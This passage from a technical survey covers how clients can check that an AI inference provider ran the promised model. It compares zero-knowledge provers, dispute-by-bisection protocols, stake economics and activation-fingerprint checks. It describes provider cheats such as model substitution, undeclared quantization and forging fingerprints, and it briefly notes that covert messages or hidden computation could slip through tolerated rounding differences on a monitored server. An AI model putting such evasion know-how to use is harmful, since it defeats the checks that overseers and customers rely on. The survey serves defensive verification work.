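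A dishonest provider can still refuse requests until a client happens to send a random number that leads to a reply the provider likes. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt. An honest provider also has to abort when a value falls out of range, but this appears to be rare. It did not happen in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause it. Someone who knows the weights could still search for an input that forces an abort.

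### Accuracy lost to integer arithmetic

Solberg compared Sable's integer models with the original Qwen models on Wikipedia text, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The comparison also included an ordinary 8-bit version of the kind providers already use. The third column gives the share of positions in the Wikipedia text where a version's highest-ranked token matches the original's.

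| Model | Version | Same top token | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit original | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary 8-bit | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sable | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit original | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary 8-bit | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Sable | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit original | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
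| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ordinary 8-bit | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sable | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The top token changes at one position in seven, but many of these changes probably swap one acceptable word for another, since test scores fall by at most 1.7 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, solves about eight fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. The ordinary 8-bit versions lose at most half a point, so most of the loss comes from Sable's integer design rather than from the use of 8-bit numbers.

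Converting a model to integers can also change the style of its answers. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B opened 527 answers by thinking aloud, compared with 92 for the original. Solberg attributes most of the model's drop in score on the test to this shift.

Some of the loss is avoidable. For Qwen2.5-32B, storing two of attention's inputs, the queries and keys, in 12 bits would remove 37% of the gap in perplexity, but Solberg estimates that it would add 30% to 68% to the proving time. For the Qwen3 models, dividing the existing precision better between queries and keys removed 23% and 53% of the gap without adding computation to the proof.

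FlashProve's integer version of Maverick ranks a different token first than the 16-bit model does at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. That looks better than Sable's result, but the models and texts differ, and Anthropic's team ran no task benchmarks. At these rates, the integer model would rank a different token first at about seven to nine positions in a 100-token greedy reply from the 16-bit model, which may be why the check of whole replies is looser.

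The integer model is also slower to serve, even for replies that nobody will check. With 32 requests of 4,096 tokens at once, Solberg's engine produced 213 tokens a second, while SGLang with the ordinary 8-bit model produced 366. The provider would therefore lose about two fifths of its output before making any proofs. Much of this gap comes from slow prompt processing, which better software might speed up.

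Song's FlashProve-Next, which is unrelated to Anthropic's similarly named project, would avoid these losses by keeping the floating-point model. In calibration runs on five models, its limits on rounding error caused no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplications. The proofs are only 8 megabytes, and one type takes about 10 milliseconds to check. But proving takes 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters, and sampling steps gives the weaker guarantee described earlier.

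### Why the overheads do not form a ranking

In the table below, the speeds for zkLLM, zkGPT, DeepProve and Sable are converted from their published times. A dash means that neither Solberg's comparison nor the one by Xia and colleagues gives a figure.

| System | Model and workload | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Overhead and its baseline | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
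| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B, 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 2.6 | 249× unmodified PyTorch, for one layer of Llama 2 7B | Under 0.2 MB | – |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, probably 32 tokens | Server processor | 1.5 | – | – | – |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M, whole sequence | Server processor | 1.4 | – | – | 1–3.7 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, one sequence at a time | One H100 | 53 | – | 4.4–7.9 MB | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | One H100 | 111 | 72–94× vLLM at 8 bits on eight H100s | 18.78 MB per request | 17 s on 24 threads |
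| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 50× its own integer engine, about 90× SGLang at 8 bits | 135 MB | 19 s on one core |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 48 | 17× its own integer engine, 41× that engine processing the tokens as a prompt | 106 MB | 20 s on one core |

Sable's overhead ratio of 50 and FlashProve's of 72 are not directly comparable because they use different baselines. Sable's baseline is the time its own engine takes, while FlashProve's is the time a fast commercial-grade server takes. Measured against SGLang, which is closer to FlashProve's baseline, Sable's overhead ratio is about 90.

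A slow baseline can make a prover look efficient. Sable's lowest overhead, 17, is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The proof for this model takes nearly as long as the one for Qwen2.5-32B, but Solberg's engine generates the model's replies slowly, at 201 milliseconds per token. When the engine only processes a 4,096-token prompt, which it does much faster, the overhead is 41.

The same proof can have very different overheads on one engine, depending on how many requests the server handles at once. Solberg's engine takes about 20 seconds to run Qwen2.5-32B on one request with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, but it handles 32 such requests together in 77 seconds, or 2.4 seconds each. If proving takes the same time per token as in the 4,096-token test, a proof for one request takes about 104 seconds. The overhead is then about 5 for a server that handles one request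 at a time and 43 for one that handles 32 together. Most of Solberg's published figures come from sequences with only 16 generated tokens.

Solberg also divides proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses, which gives 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Attestable. The fifty-fold improvement on zkLLM is too large for faster GPUs alone to explain, but the small differences among the newer systems mean little because the systems do different work. FlashProve does extra work to hide the weights, but its short inputs need little attention computation. Sable proves every token and the random draws. It also needs 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds on Qwen3-30B-A3B, partly because it must handle the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights although each token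 uses only 3.3 billion.

### Gaps between specification, protocol and code

All these guarantees assume that the software implements the mathematics correctly. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove three properties of FlashProve's protocol: an honest provider passes the check, a false statement almost never does (soundness), and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. The team also wrote a checker in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

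The Lean checker is slow, so clients would normally use a faster one written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that they always agree but doesn't prove it, and an attacker would look for a malformed file that nobody had thought to test. An auditor who suspects a proof can run the Lean checker as well.

No part of the prover has been formally verified. This matters more for secrecy than for soundness. A bug in the prover cannot make a correct checker accept a false statement, but if it made the random masking numbers predictable, the proofs could leak the weights and still pass every check.

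FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the three match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express what the paper describes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives similar advice for mathematics. Lean code is important evidence, but if an AI wrote it, readers need to run some tests before relying on it, and Lean itself has had a soundness bug. A large Lean project can also leave a property unproved. Song's has 696 declarations with no skipped steps but still lacks the zero-knowledge argument for the version that produced the 450-second result.

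Sable has no machine-checked proof of its protocol and relies on a written analysis and tests. In one test, Solberg corrupted each message of a proof for a small model, one at a time, and the checker rejected every altered proof. In another, the checker rejected a forged proof that exploited wrapping around the modulus, but accepted it after Solberg removed a single bound from the code.

Missing conditions can go unnoticed for years, even in systems that protect a great deal of money. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency Zcash disclosed one in Orchard, a part of its network that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. According to Axiom, a company that works on the proof system OpenVM, the flaw could have let someone spend the same coins repeatedly and so create unlimited counterfeit money. It went undetected through testing and audits from 2022 until a security researcher found it with one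 of Anthropic's models. Provers for language models are newer and have had less scrutiny, and the zkLLM code that accepted altered weights shows that they can have similar gaps. Axiom's response for OpenVM is to derive the Lean model from the production code, so that the theorems apply to the program people run.

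## Settling disputes by rerunning the computation

FlashProve and Sable need dozens of times as much computation to prove an answer as to produce it, and the provider must do this extra work even for answers that nobody doubts. Optimistic verification avoids that work by accepting each result by default and rerunning the computation only if someone disputes it.

Deciding who is right is hard because a checker who disputes an answer may also be lying or mistaken. *Game of Coding* (2026) points out that a blockchain cannot by itself tell a false alarm from a genuine one. A judge with enough hardware could rerun the whole model, but then the user could have given the judge the job in the first place. A smart contract has far too little computing capacity to rerun the model. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) estimates that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices on Ethereum would use over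 3 billion gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. That is far more than one block allows, and Maverick needs about 17 times as many multiplications for a single token.

In 2011 the cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described refereed delegation, a method that lets a referee with little computing power find out which party's result is wrong. It gives the correct result if at least one party is honest, whereas a majority vote fails once most are dishonest. *TrueBit* (Reitwiessner, 2016) presented it as a way to run long computations for Ethereum, and the networks Arbitrum and Optimism now use it to process transactions off the main chain.

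### Finding one wrong step in a million

If two parties run the same program from the same starting state and get different results, some step must have taken them from the same state to different states. The referee finds this step by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of steps that could contain it.

Suppose the program has 1,048,576 steps and the provider cheats at step 700,000. The referee asks both parties for a hash of the machine's state after 524,288 steps. The hashes match, so the disputed step is in the second half. The hashes after 786,432 steps differ, so the disputed step is no later than step 786,432. The next two comparisons, at 655,360 and 720,896, give a match and a mismatch. Each comparison halves the range, and 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, so 20 comparisons leave a single step. The parties agree on the state after 699,999 steps but disagree on the state after 700,000. The referee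 executes that one step to see who is right.

Lying about intermediate states does not help the provider, because the referee always narrows the dispute to a range whose starting state both parties accept and whose final state they dispute. The honest party accepts only correct states, so the provider eventually has to defend a false step from a correct starting state.

Before the run, the parties must commit to the program, the weights and the input, including the sampling seed, because these determine the starting state. Allen and colleagues describe a version in which each party also hashes its memory after every step and commits to the complete list of hashes, so that neither can change its account during the search.

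The referee needs only a small part of the memory to execute the last step. In opML, each state is the root of a Merkle tree over 4 gigabytes of memory, with 27 levels and 32-byte leaves. For an instruction that reads one number, the referee needs one leaf and the 27 hashes that connect it to the root, less than a kilobyte in all. If the instruction writes a new number, the referee uses the same hashes to compute the new root.

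### From processor instructions to model operators

Conway and colleagues adapted this method to AI by compiling a model's program for a virtual machine that simulates a processor with the simple MIPS instruction set. An Ethereum contract contains an identical virtual machine and can execute the one disputed instruction. The provider normally runs a faster version of the same program on its own hardware.

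Searching the whole run at this level would require both parties to execute the entire model in the virtual machine, without a GPU. The 26 gigabytes of weights in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA would not fit in the virtual machine's memory. opML therefore searches in two phases. The parties first look for the disputed operation in the model, such as one matrix multiplication, and can use GPUs for this. They then run only that operation in the virtual machine and search its instructions. Conway and Yao report in *opML is All You Need* that a complete challenge for the LLaMA model took less than 20 minutes on an ordinary PC without a GPU, using a local test copy of Ethereum. According to Allen and colleagues, large matrix operations remain a weakness because the virtual machine cannot work in parallel and has to update the Merkle tree each time it writes to memory.

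*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) stops the search at a whole operator, a basic operation on arrays of numbers, which the referee then computes. Verde covers training as well as inference. A client gives the same training job to at least two providers, which save checkpoints of the model during training. If their final models differ, each provider sends the referee the hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first interval that ends in a mismatch. The providers rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints until they have isolated one training step.

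Saving more checkpoints reduces the computation needed to settle a dispute but takes more storage. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a provider has to rerun less than 6% of the training, and the saved weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100, it reruns less than 1.1%, but the weights take up a few terabytes. The providers send all the hashes for a level at once, because with so few checkpoints this is faster than bisection.

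The referee then searches the operators within the disputed step. For every operator, each provider sends a hash that covers the operation and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operator whose hashes don't match and checks what differs. If the providers name different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the client's model. If their inputs differ, the referee asks where each input came from, and only the honest provider can trace its version back to the agreed checkpoint or to an earlier operator. The referee has to run the operator only if the outputs differ, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A client's own computer might manage that, but an Ethereum contract could not, since Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

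Arbigraph, by Mirkin, Chen and colleagues (2025), is designed for contracts and for programs whose next step depends on the data. An earlier protocol, Agatha, had to lay out every possible path in advance. In Arbigraph, the parties commit to one graph that describes the program, including its branches, and another that records the actual execution. Reading or writing memory takes constant time, and independent parts of the program can run in parallel. In tests on language-model inference and matrix multiplication, the speed-up from parallel execution grew in proportion to the matrix dimensions.

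*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) also searches a graph of operators, but it allows honest results to differ slightly. The provider divides the disputed part of the model into slices, and the challenger picks the first slice whose output deviates too far. With two slices per round, a dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds. For BERT-large, a smaller model, using 12 slices instead of two reduced the rounds from about 11 to three. For a reply of many tokens, the parties would first search for the disputed token and then for the operator.

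| System | Unit of dispute | What the referee must do | Measured cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opML | One virtual-machine instruction | Execute it in an Ethereum contract | Under 20 minutes to challenge a 7B model on a PC | Slow memory updates and no parallel execution in the virtual machine |
| Verde | One operator | Compute it, if the outputs differ | 58–126% more running time for Llama models on an A100, for each of at least two providers | 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU; the referee's work is too heavy for a contract |
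| Arbigraph | One step of the execution graph | Check it in a contract, tested on the Avalanche blockchain | Parallel speed-up proportional to matrix dimension | Honest results must match exactly |
| TAO | One operator | Check a proof or count a committee's votes | 0.3% more latency; a dispute costs the challenger 0.39–1.24 passes through the model | Needs calibration for each set-up and, in close cases, an honest majority |

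The overhead measurements cover different things, so they do not show which system has the least overhead. Allen and colleagues list as an open question how much overhead these methods add compared with ordinary GPU serving.

### Making honest machines agree

Bisection finds a mismatch, whatever its cause. If a provider uses an H100 and an honest checker uses an older GPU that adds numbers in a different order, their states may differ in the last digit from the first layer onwards. The search then ends at that harmless difference instead of at any later fraud. If the referee's own calculation matches only one party's, an honest party could lose its deposit.

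opML prevents this with fixed-point arithmetic and with software that performs floating-point operations identically on every machine. Fixed-point numbers cost some accuracy, as they do in proof systems.

RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues wrote for Verde, keeps floating point but fixes the order of operations. A GPU can still compute many entries of a matrix product at once, because the entries are independent, but it adds up the products within each entry one at a time in a set order. On an A100, inference took 58% longer than with standard PyTorch for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 98% longer for an 8-billion-parameter one, so a provider would lose 37% and 49% of its throughput. On a T4, an older and smaller GPU, the 1-billion-parameter model took more than three times as long.

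These comparisons understate the loss for most commercial services because the baseline is PyTorch at 32 bits, the only precision RepOps supports. A provider that now serves a model at 16 or 8 bits would also lose the speed and memory savings of the smaller format. RepOps also does not yet coordinate several GPUs, and at 32 bits Maverick's weights would fill 1.6 terabytes, more than one GPU can hold.

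Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in an order that does not depend on how many requests share the GPU, but another type of GPU may still give a different result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites a throughput loss of about 20% for the kernels of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, but DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the kernels of its V4 models.

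Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows that a checker often doesn't need special kernels. Two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU type, weights, software versions, batch size, and way of splitting the model among GPUs all stayed the same. The exceptions were a few kernels for integer weights that use atomic additions, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

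A provider can therefore record these conditions without changing its serving software and with practically no loss of throughput. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider needs to log one extra number per pass, or a few more if the server processes new prompts and ongoing replies together. The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, so a checker does not have to read other customers' prompts.

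A checker who has a different GPU can use Cankaya's emulator, which runs on ordinary processors and reproduces each rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. In an attention block of Qwen3-4B, with a 4,000-token input, all 71 million values matched exactly. Cankaya expects emulation to take at least ten times the processor time of the bare arithmetic. The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models such as Maverick, and it does not cover training, where atomic additions are more common.

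Exact matching also helps an auditor detect changes in precision, GPU type or batch size, because these usually alter the rounding. A provider therefore cannot dismiss an unexplained mismatch as noise.

### Accepting deviations within calibrated bounds

TAO leaves the order of operations to the hardware and sets limits on how far each operator's output may deviate. One set of limits comes from theory. A 32-bit operation rounds its result by at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about one part in 17 million. If a chip adds n numbers one after another, the error in the total is at most

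(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × the sum of their absolute values.

For 4,096 numbers, the factor in front of the sum is about 0.024%. In practice, rounding errors partly cancel. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a bound with a factor of about 4u√(n − 1) holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. TAO uses this bound, which is 16 times tighter in the example.

The other limits come from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran sample inputs through each model on different types of GPU and recorded how far each operator's outputs differed. They set the limits at three times the largest differences to leave a safety margin. For the language models, measured deviations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

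In TAO, once a dispute has narrowed to one operator, an output beyond the theoretical limit proves the provider wrong. If the output is within that limit but outside the measured one, a committee reruns the operator and votes. The vote requires most of the committee to be honest, a condition that refereed delegation was meant to avoid. New chips or software can push honest results outside the measured limits, so someone has to repeat the calibration.

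TAO adds very little overhead in normal operation. Its required software settings increased Qwen3-8B's latency by 0.3%. The test used 32-bit numbers, like the tests of RepOps. A provider could use a lower precision with TAO, but it would have to declare this in advance and calibrate the limits for it.

Yao and colleagues say that a substituted model or undeclared quantization typically produces results far outside even the theoretical tolerance limits. A more careful cheat could run the right model but slightly alter many intermediate values so that a different token ranks highest. The team simulated this attack using an optimisation method to search for the most effective changes. Up to 2.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded within the theoretical limits, but none of the 1,250 attacks on each model succeeded within the measured limits. The measured limits also led to no false disputes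 in 1,000 honest runs.

But the failed attacks still changed the scores. They mostly targeted tokens far behind the leader, with an average gap of roughly 18 points even in the group with the smallest gaps. Within the measured limits, the attacks narrowed the gap by about 0.8 points on average. When two tokens are 0.8 points apart, one is about 2.2 times as likely as the other, which is common when a model has two reasonable ways to continue a sentence. A cheat could probably choose between two such tokens without exceeding the limits.

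Yao and colleagues suggest breaking near ties between tokens with a rule fixed in advance, such as one that uses a seed derived from public data. Honest machines would then make the same choice, and the provider could not pick the token it preferred. The provider would still have some freedom at the boundary, where a small change can determine whether two tokens count as nearly tied.

This remaining freedom matters little to a customer who wants to know that the right model answered, but exact matching is safer for an inspector who suspects the provider of hiding something. Cankaya warns that a provider could send covert messages through its choice of permitted results, and that unexplained rounding differences could conceal extra computation on a monitored server.

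### Who can file a challenge

All these protocols fail if no honest party checks the result. If every provider that a Verde client hires is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's false result. Hiring two companies also gives less protection if both rent machines in the same data centre, because one fault or break-in could affect both.

In opML and TAO, anyone can act as the checker, but nobody has to, and whether checkers are paid is a separate question. A checker must be online when the result appears and have hardware comparable to the provider's, because it has to rerun the model to know whether to dispute the result. For Maverick, that means a server with several data-centre GPUs, which rules out most users.

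The checker also needs the input. In a reply to Conway and Yao's post, a reader described a simple attack on opML. The provider publishes a false result and the Merkle root of the starting state but keeps the input secret. Nobody else can rerun the computation, so the provider only has to wait for the challenge period to end. Conway and Yao agreed that opML's security depends on every checker having access to the model and the input. A short input can go on the blockchain, while a large one, such as an image, needs an outside storage service that keeps it available. The reader also suggested letting checkers demand that the provider publish a missing input.

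Publishing the input is unacceptable if it is a private prompt. The user could give it to a chosen checker, who would have to keep it confidential. The verification service EigenAI instead reruns the encrypted request inside a TEE.

Closed weights are a bigger obstacle, because outsiders cannot rerun a model they do not have, even if the provider has committed to its weights. Yao and colleagues therefore limit TAO to open models and to settings where authorised checkers have access. A company could license a few auditors to hold its weights, but its customers would have to trust that at least one auditor was honest and paying attention. A referee computing a disputed matrix multiplication would still need the weights in that matrix, and if the referee were a public contract, those weights would become public.

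### How long the challenge window should be

The challenge window is the period in which a checker can dispute a result before it becomes final. In TAO, the provider receives the user's payment when the window closes without a challenge. The window must be long enough for a checker to obtain the input, rerun the model and get a challenge recorded.

Networks such as Optimism typically allow seven days for a challenge. Conway and Yao expect opML to need less than ten minutes, because it does not maintain a ledger of money and AI outputs require less security. Their reasoning is sound for a chat reply, which the user can read at once while only the payment waits. It is less convincing when a contract acts on the answer, for instance by paying out bets on an election. A cheat might also try to keep a challenge off the blockchain until the window closes, which is much easier for ten minutes than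 for a week.

A dispute adds delay and can continue after the window closes. After a challenge, TAO freezes the provider's deposit until the dispute is over. Each party has a time limit for every move, and a cheat can use all of it. If each party may take an hour per round, 20 rounds of bisection could last 40 hours. Dividing the program into 12 parts each round would reduce the search to six rounds and 12 hours. Conway and Yao also suggest ending the search early with a cryptographic proof of the remaining steps. A proof that covered 1,024 steps would save ten of the 20 bisection rounds.

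They also argued that opML could finalise a result sooner than a proof system when proving takes longer than the window. Their example was a proof for a model with just one million parameters, which took around 80 minutes. FlashProve now proves a batch of 24 short Maverick requests in less than four minutes, so a ten-minute window is slower for such requests. opML still needs much less computation.

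A client who needs certainty sooner can hire two providers at the start, as in Verde, and compare their answers. If the answers match, the client doesn't have to wait for a challenge window to close, but it pays for at least two runs of every request.

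## Random checks, stakes and penalties

Hiring two providers for every request doubles the bill. A client can avoid most of that expense by checking only a random sample of requests, as long as the penalty for cheating is large enough. The provider puts down a deposit, called its stake, which is confiscated, or "slashed", when a check exposes a false result.

### How large the stake has to be

Suppose a provider gains g by cheating on one request if nobody notices, and loses its stake S if someone does. A checker examines each request with probability p, and an examination exposes the cheat with probability d. The overall chance of exposure is pd, so cheating earns (1 − pd)g − pdS on average. Honesty pays better when this is negative, which means

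S > g(1 − pd)/(pd).

A provider might save half a cent by answering with a smaller model instead of Maverick. If p is 1% and d is 95%, pd is 0.95%, and the stake has to be about 104 times the saving, or 52 cents.

The number 104 is also the average number of times a provider cheats undetected before it is first caught, so the stake has to exceed what the provider expects to gain by then. This assumes that the penalty follows immediately. If check results arrive a day late and the provider cheats on a million requests in the meantime, it gains $5,000, and a stake of 52 cents does not deter it. Future business works like an additional stake for a provider with a good reputation, but an anonymous provider risks only its deposit.

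A provider that cheats repeatedly will probably be caught, since the chance that 500 independent cheats all escape notice is 0.9905⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.8%. A single valuable cheat is much harder to deter. If a contract pays out bets according to a model's answer, one false answer might be worth $1 million, and the provider would need a stake of about $104 million to be deterred from giving it. Checking every such request would reduce the required stake to about $53,000, but the checker would have to know in advance which requests are valuable.

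The value of d depends on the kind of cheat. If a method cannot detect a particular cheat, d is zero, no stake is large enough to deter it, and the provider can repeat it indefinitely.

### Why rational checkers stop checking

So far p has been a fixed number, but someone has to do the checking and pay for it. If checkers earn a reward only when they expose a false result, they earn nothing while all providers are honest, so they stop checking. Providers can then cheat without being caught. Economists and blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

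In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) analyse checking as a game between one provider and one checker. A check costs C and always detects a false result. The checker receives the provider's stake for exposing a false result and loses L for letting one through.

| | Provider cheats | Provider is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker gets S − C, provider loses S | Checker loses C, provider gets 0 |
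| Checker does not check | Checker loses L, provider gains g | Both get 0 |

In every cell, one of the two would do better by changing its choice, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Each acts at random, with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. If the provider cheats with probability q, checking earns qS − C on average and not checking earns −qL. These are equal when q = C/(S + L). If p is the probability of a check, the provider is indifferent when (1 − p)g = pS, so p = g/(S + g). This matches the deterrence condition for a check that never fails.

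If a provider stakes 52 cents and gains half a cent by cheating, and a check costs half a cent for a checker with nothing to lose, the provider cheats on 0.96% of requests and the checker examines 0.95% of them. About one reply in a hundred is then false, and nearly all the false replies go undetected. Raising the stake to $5.20 reduces both rates to about 0.1%. A larger stake makes cheating rarer, which makes checking less worthwhile.

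The result looks better when the possible gain is enormous. Mamageishvili and Felten give the example of a blockchain network with $1 billion to steal, a $1 million stake, a check that costs $1 and a checker who could lose $100,000. The provider makes a false claim about one time in 1.1 million, and the checker checks 99.9% of the time. With 12 checkers instead of one, each checks only 44% of the time, and false claims become almost four times as frequent because the checkers who find one share the reward. Conway and colleagues derive the same cheating probability for opML. Real systems may have less cheating than these formulas predict, since some people check for the public good or to protect their reputation.

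*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that correct results are the equilibrium. But it assumes that every false result has some chance of being challenged, and the dilemma calls into question whether anyone will check.

### Giving checkers a reason to look

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that no system of payments can make honesty by both sides stable if checking costs something, an honest result always passes, and checkers report only "success" or "fail". When every result is honest, a checker can report "success" without looking and give the same answer as one who did the work. The remedies therefore either deliberately make some results fail or require checkers to report more than "success" or "fail".

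The organiser can plant deliberate errors so that some results fail. If the rate of planted errors is above C/(S + L), checking is always the better choice. In the example with the 52-cent stake, the organiser must plant an error in just over 0.96% of requests and pay a reward of 52 cents for each. That averages half a cent per request, the full cost of checking, so planted errors do not make checking cheaper. They must also resemble real cheating, or checkers will learn to look only for the planted kind. *Looking for Attention* (2025) studies random tests of whether checkers are online, and derives conditions under which staying online is their only optimal strategy when providers are honest.

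Mamageishvili and Felten's remedy is to make checkers publish their results at random times. A checker has to compute the result to find out whether it must publish. The payment for publishing a correct result also covers earlier checks that didn't require publication. If checkers have to publish often enough, doing the computation every time becomes a stable strategy.

Both remedies are simple if a trusted organiser knows the right answers. Zhao and colleagues want to do without one, so they combine planted errors with peer prediction, which pays each checker according to how its report compares with those of other checkers. They show that payments can be set so that, if the other checkers are honest, an honest checker at least covers its costs and one that guesses makes no profit. Checkers that agree to report "success" threaten any such scheme, and much of the paper is about choosing payments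 that withstand a limited number of colluders.

A lazy checker can also challenge results at random, hoping to hit a false one. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) finds equilibria in which checkers sometimes do this. Requiring a deposit from challengers makes random challenges expensive, but it also discourages honest checkers from challenging results they are unsure about.

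### Proof of sampling

In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) propose that a second server repeat a random sample of requests. In their design for AI inference, called spML, the user sends a request to a randomly chosen server, which returns a signed answer. With probability p, the protocol then picks another server at random, and the user sends it the same request. The user compares hashes of the two answers. If they match, both servers receive their payment R. If they differ, all the servers in the network vote on whether each was dishonest, and a server loses its stake if two thirds of the votes go against it.

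The second server has to return an answer without having seen the first one, so it cannot simply report "success". Zhang and Wang show that honesty is the only equilibrium if

p > C/((1 − r)(R + S)),

where C is the cost of running the model and r is the share of servers that one party controls. With a cost of half a cent, a payment of one cent, a stake of 52 cents and r = 10%, the protocol has to repeat about 1.05% of requests. If one party controls half the servers, the figure rises to 1.9%. Either way, the extra computation is tiny compared with that of a cryptographic proof.

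One of the formula's strong assumptions is that the gain from undetected cheating equals the normal payment, so the formula does not cover a false answer that wins a $1 million bet. Zhang and Wang's general theorem allows for larger gains, but these require larger stakes or more checks.

Another assumption is that two dishonest answers never match unless the servers collude. But two servers that independently use the same popular 4-bit version of Maverick to save money could easily produce identical answers, because the protocol gives both the same seed and makes execution deterministic. If most servers did this, the honest server's answer would differ from theirs, and it might be punished after a vote among the others.

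Finally, honest answers must always match. spML ensures this with fixed-point arithmetic and software floating point, which have the drawbacks described in the previous section. *MarginGate* (2026) found that on ordinary GPU software, changing only the batch size altered 0.32% to 0.59% of tokens in two Llama models, counting only positions before the texts had diverged. If these changes are independent, 47% to 69% of honest 200-token replies would differ in at least one token, and comparing hashes would wrongly flag the servers that produced them.

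### Activation fingerprints and token comparisons

Statistical checks tolerate small numerical differences and take much less computing time than generating the reply again. The checker still needs the model's weights, but it runs the model over the prompt and finished reply in one parallel pass, as some provers do. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the reply token by token.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses such a pass to check a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the final layer. Large values work well because rounding errors most distort values near zero, which are often left over when larger numbers cancel out. The provider encodes the values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing all the final-layer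 values for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes. The fingerprints for a 1,024-token reply total about 8 kilobytes, compared with 18.78 megabytes for a FlashProve proof.

The checker recomputes the 128 values and compares them with the fingerprint. Each floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. TOPLOC limits how many exponents may differ and, where they agree, the average difference between the mantissas. For 16-bit numbers, the limit on this average is 10 units, and the largest average between honest runs on different GPUs was 6.3. When a provider used 16-bit arithmetic instead of 32-bit, the average was at least 27,892 units, and the limit was 256.

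Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC made no errors in their tests. It distinguished four models on 2,000 prompts, and also detected hidden instructions, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement, and a drop in precision from 32 to 16 bits. With no false alarms in 2,000 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. Distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic matters most commercially, but it is harder because the margin is small. The team thinks doing so reliably may require the provider and checker to use the same hardware set-up and attention software.

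TOPLOC has a more serious gap. A provider can let a small model write the reply and then run the real model over it once, in the same fast parallel pass that the checker uses. The resulting fingerprint is genuine, so the check always passes and no stake deters the cheating. A rational provider has reason to cheat this way because it saves most of the cost of honest generation.

Comparing the tokens themselves helps to close this gap. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the checker use the same sampling seed, and the checker compares each token with the one a trusted copy of the model would have drawn. A small model's text will often contain tokens that the real model would not have drawn with that seed. This version, Token-DiFR, needs no data beyond the reply. It detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, which means that a quantized sample almost always looked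 more suspicious than an honest one. A second version, Activation-DiFR, adds compressed activations and needed only two tokens. An AUC describes performance over all possible thresholds, so it can't simply replace d in the deterrence formula.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) compares a model's token scores with those from an ideal full-precision run. If rounding errors are the only source of difference, the distance between the scores should stay within a stable, predictable range. Another model or aggressive quantization should produce much larger distances. The method also has to keep the two runs aligned when their tokens differ. According to *Seal, Then Sample*, IMMACULATE applies verifiable computation only to selected requests. A system can check a few requests thoroughly, check small parts of many requests, or do both.

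### A substituted model or a fabricated trace

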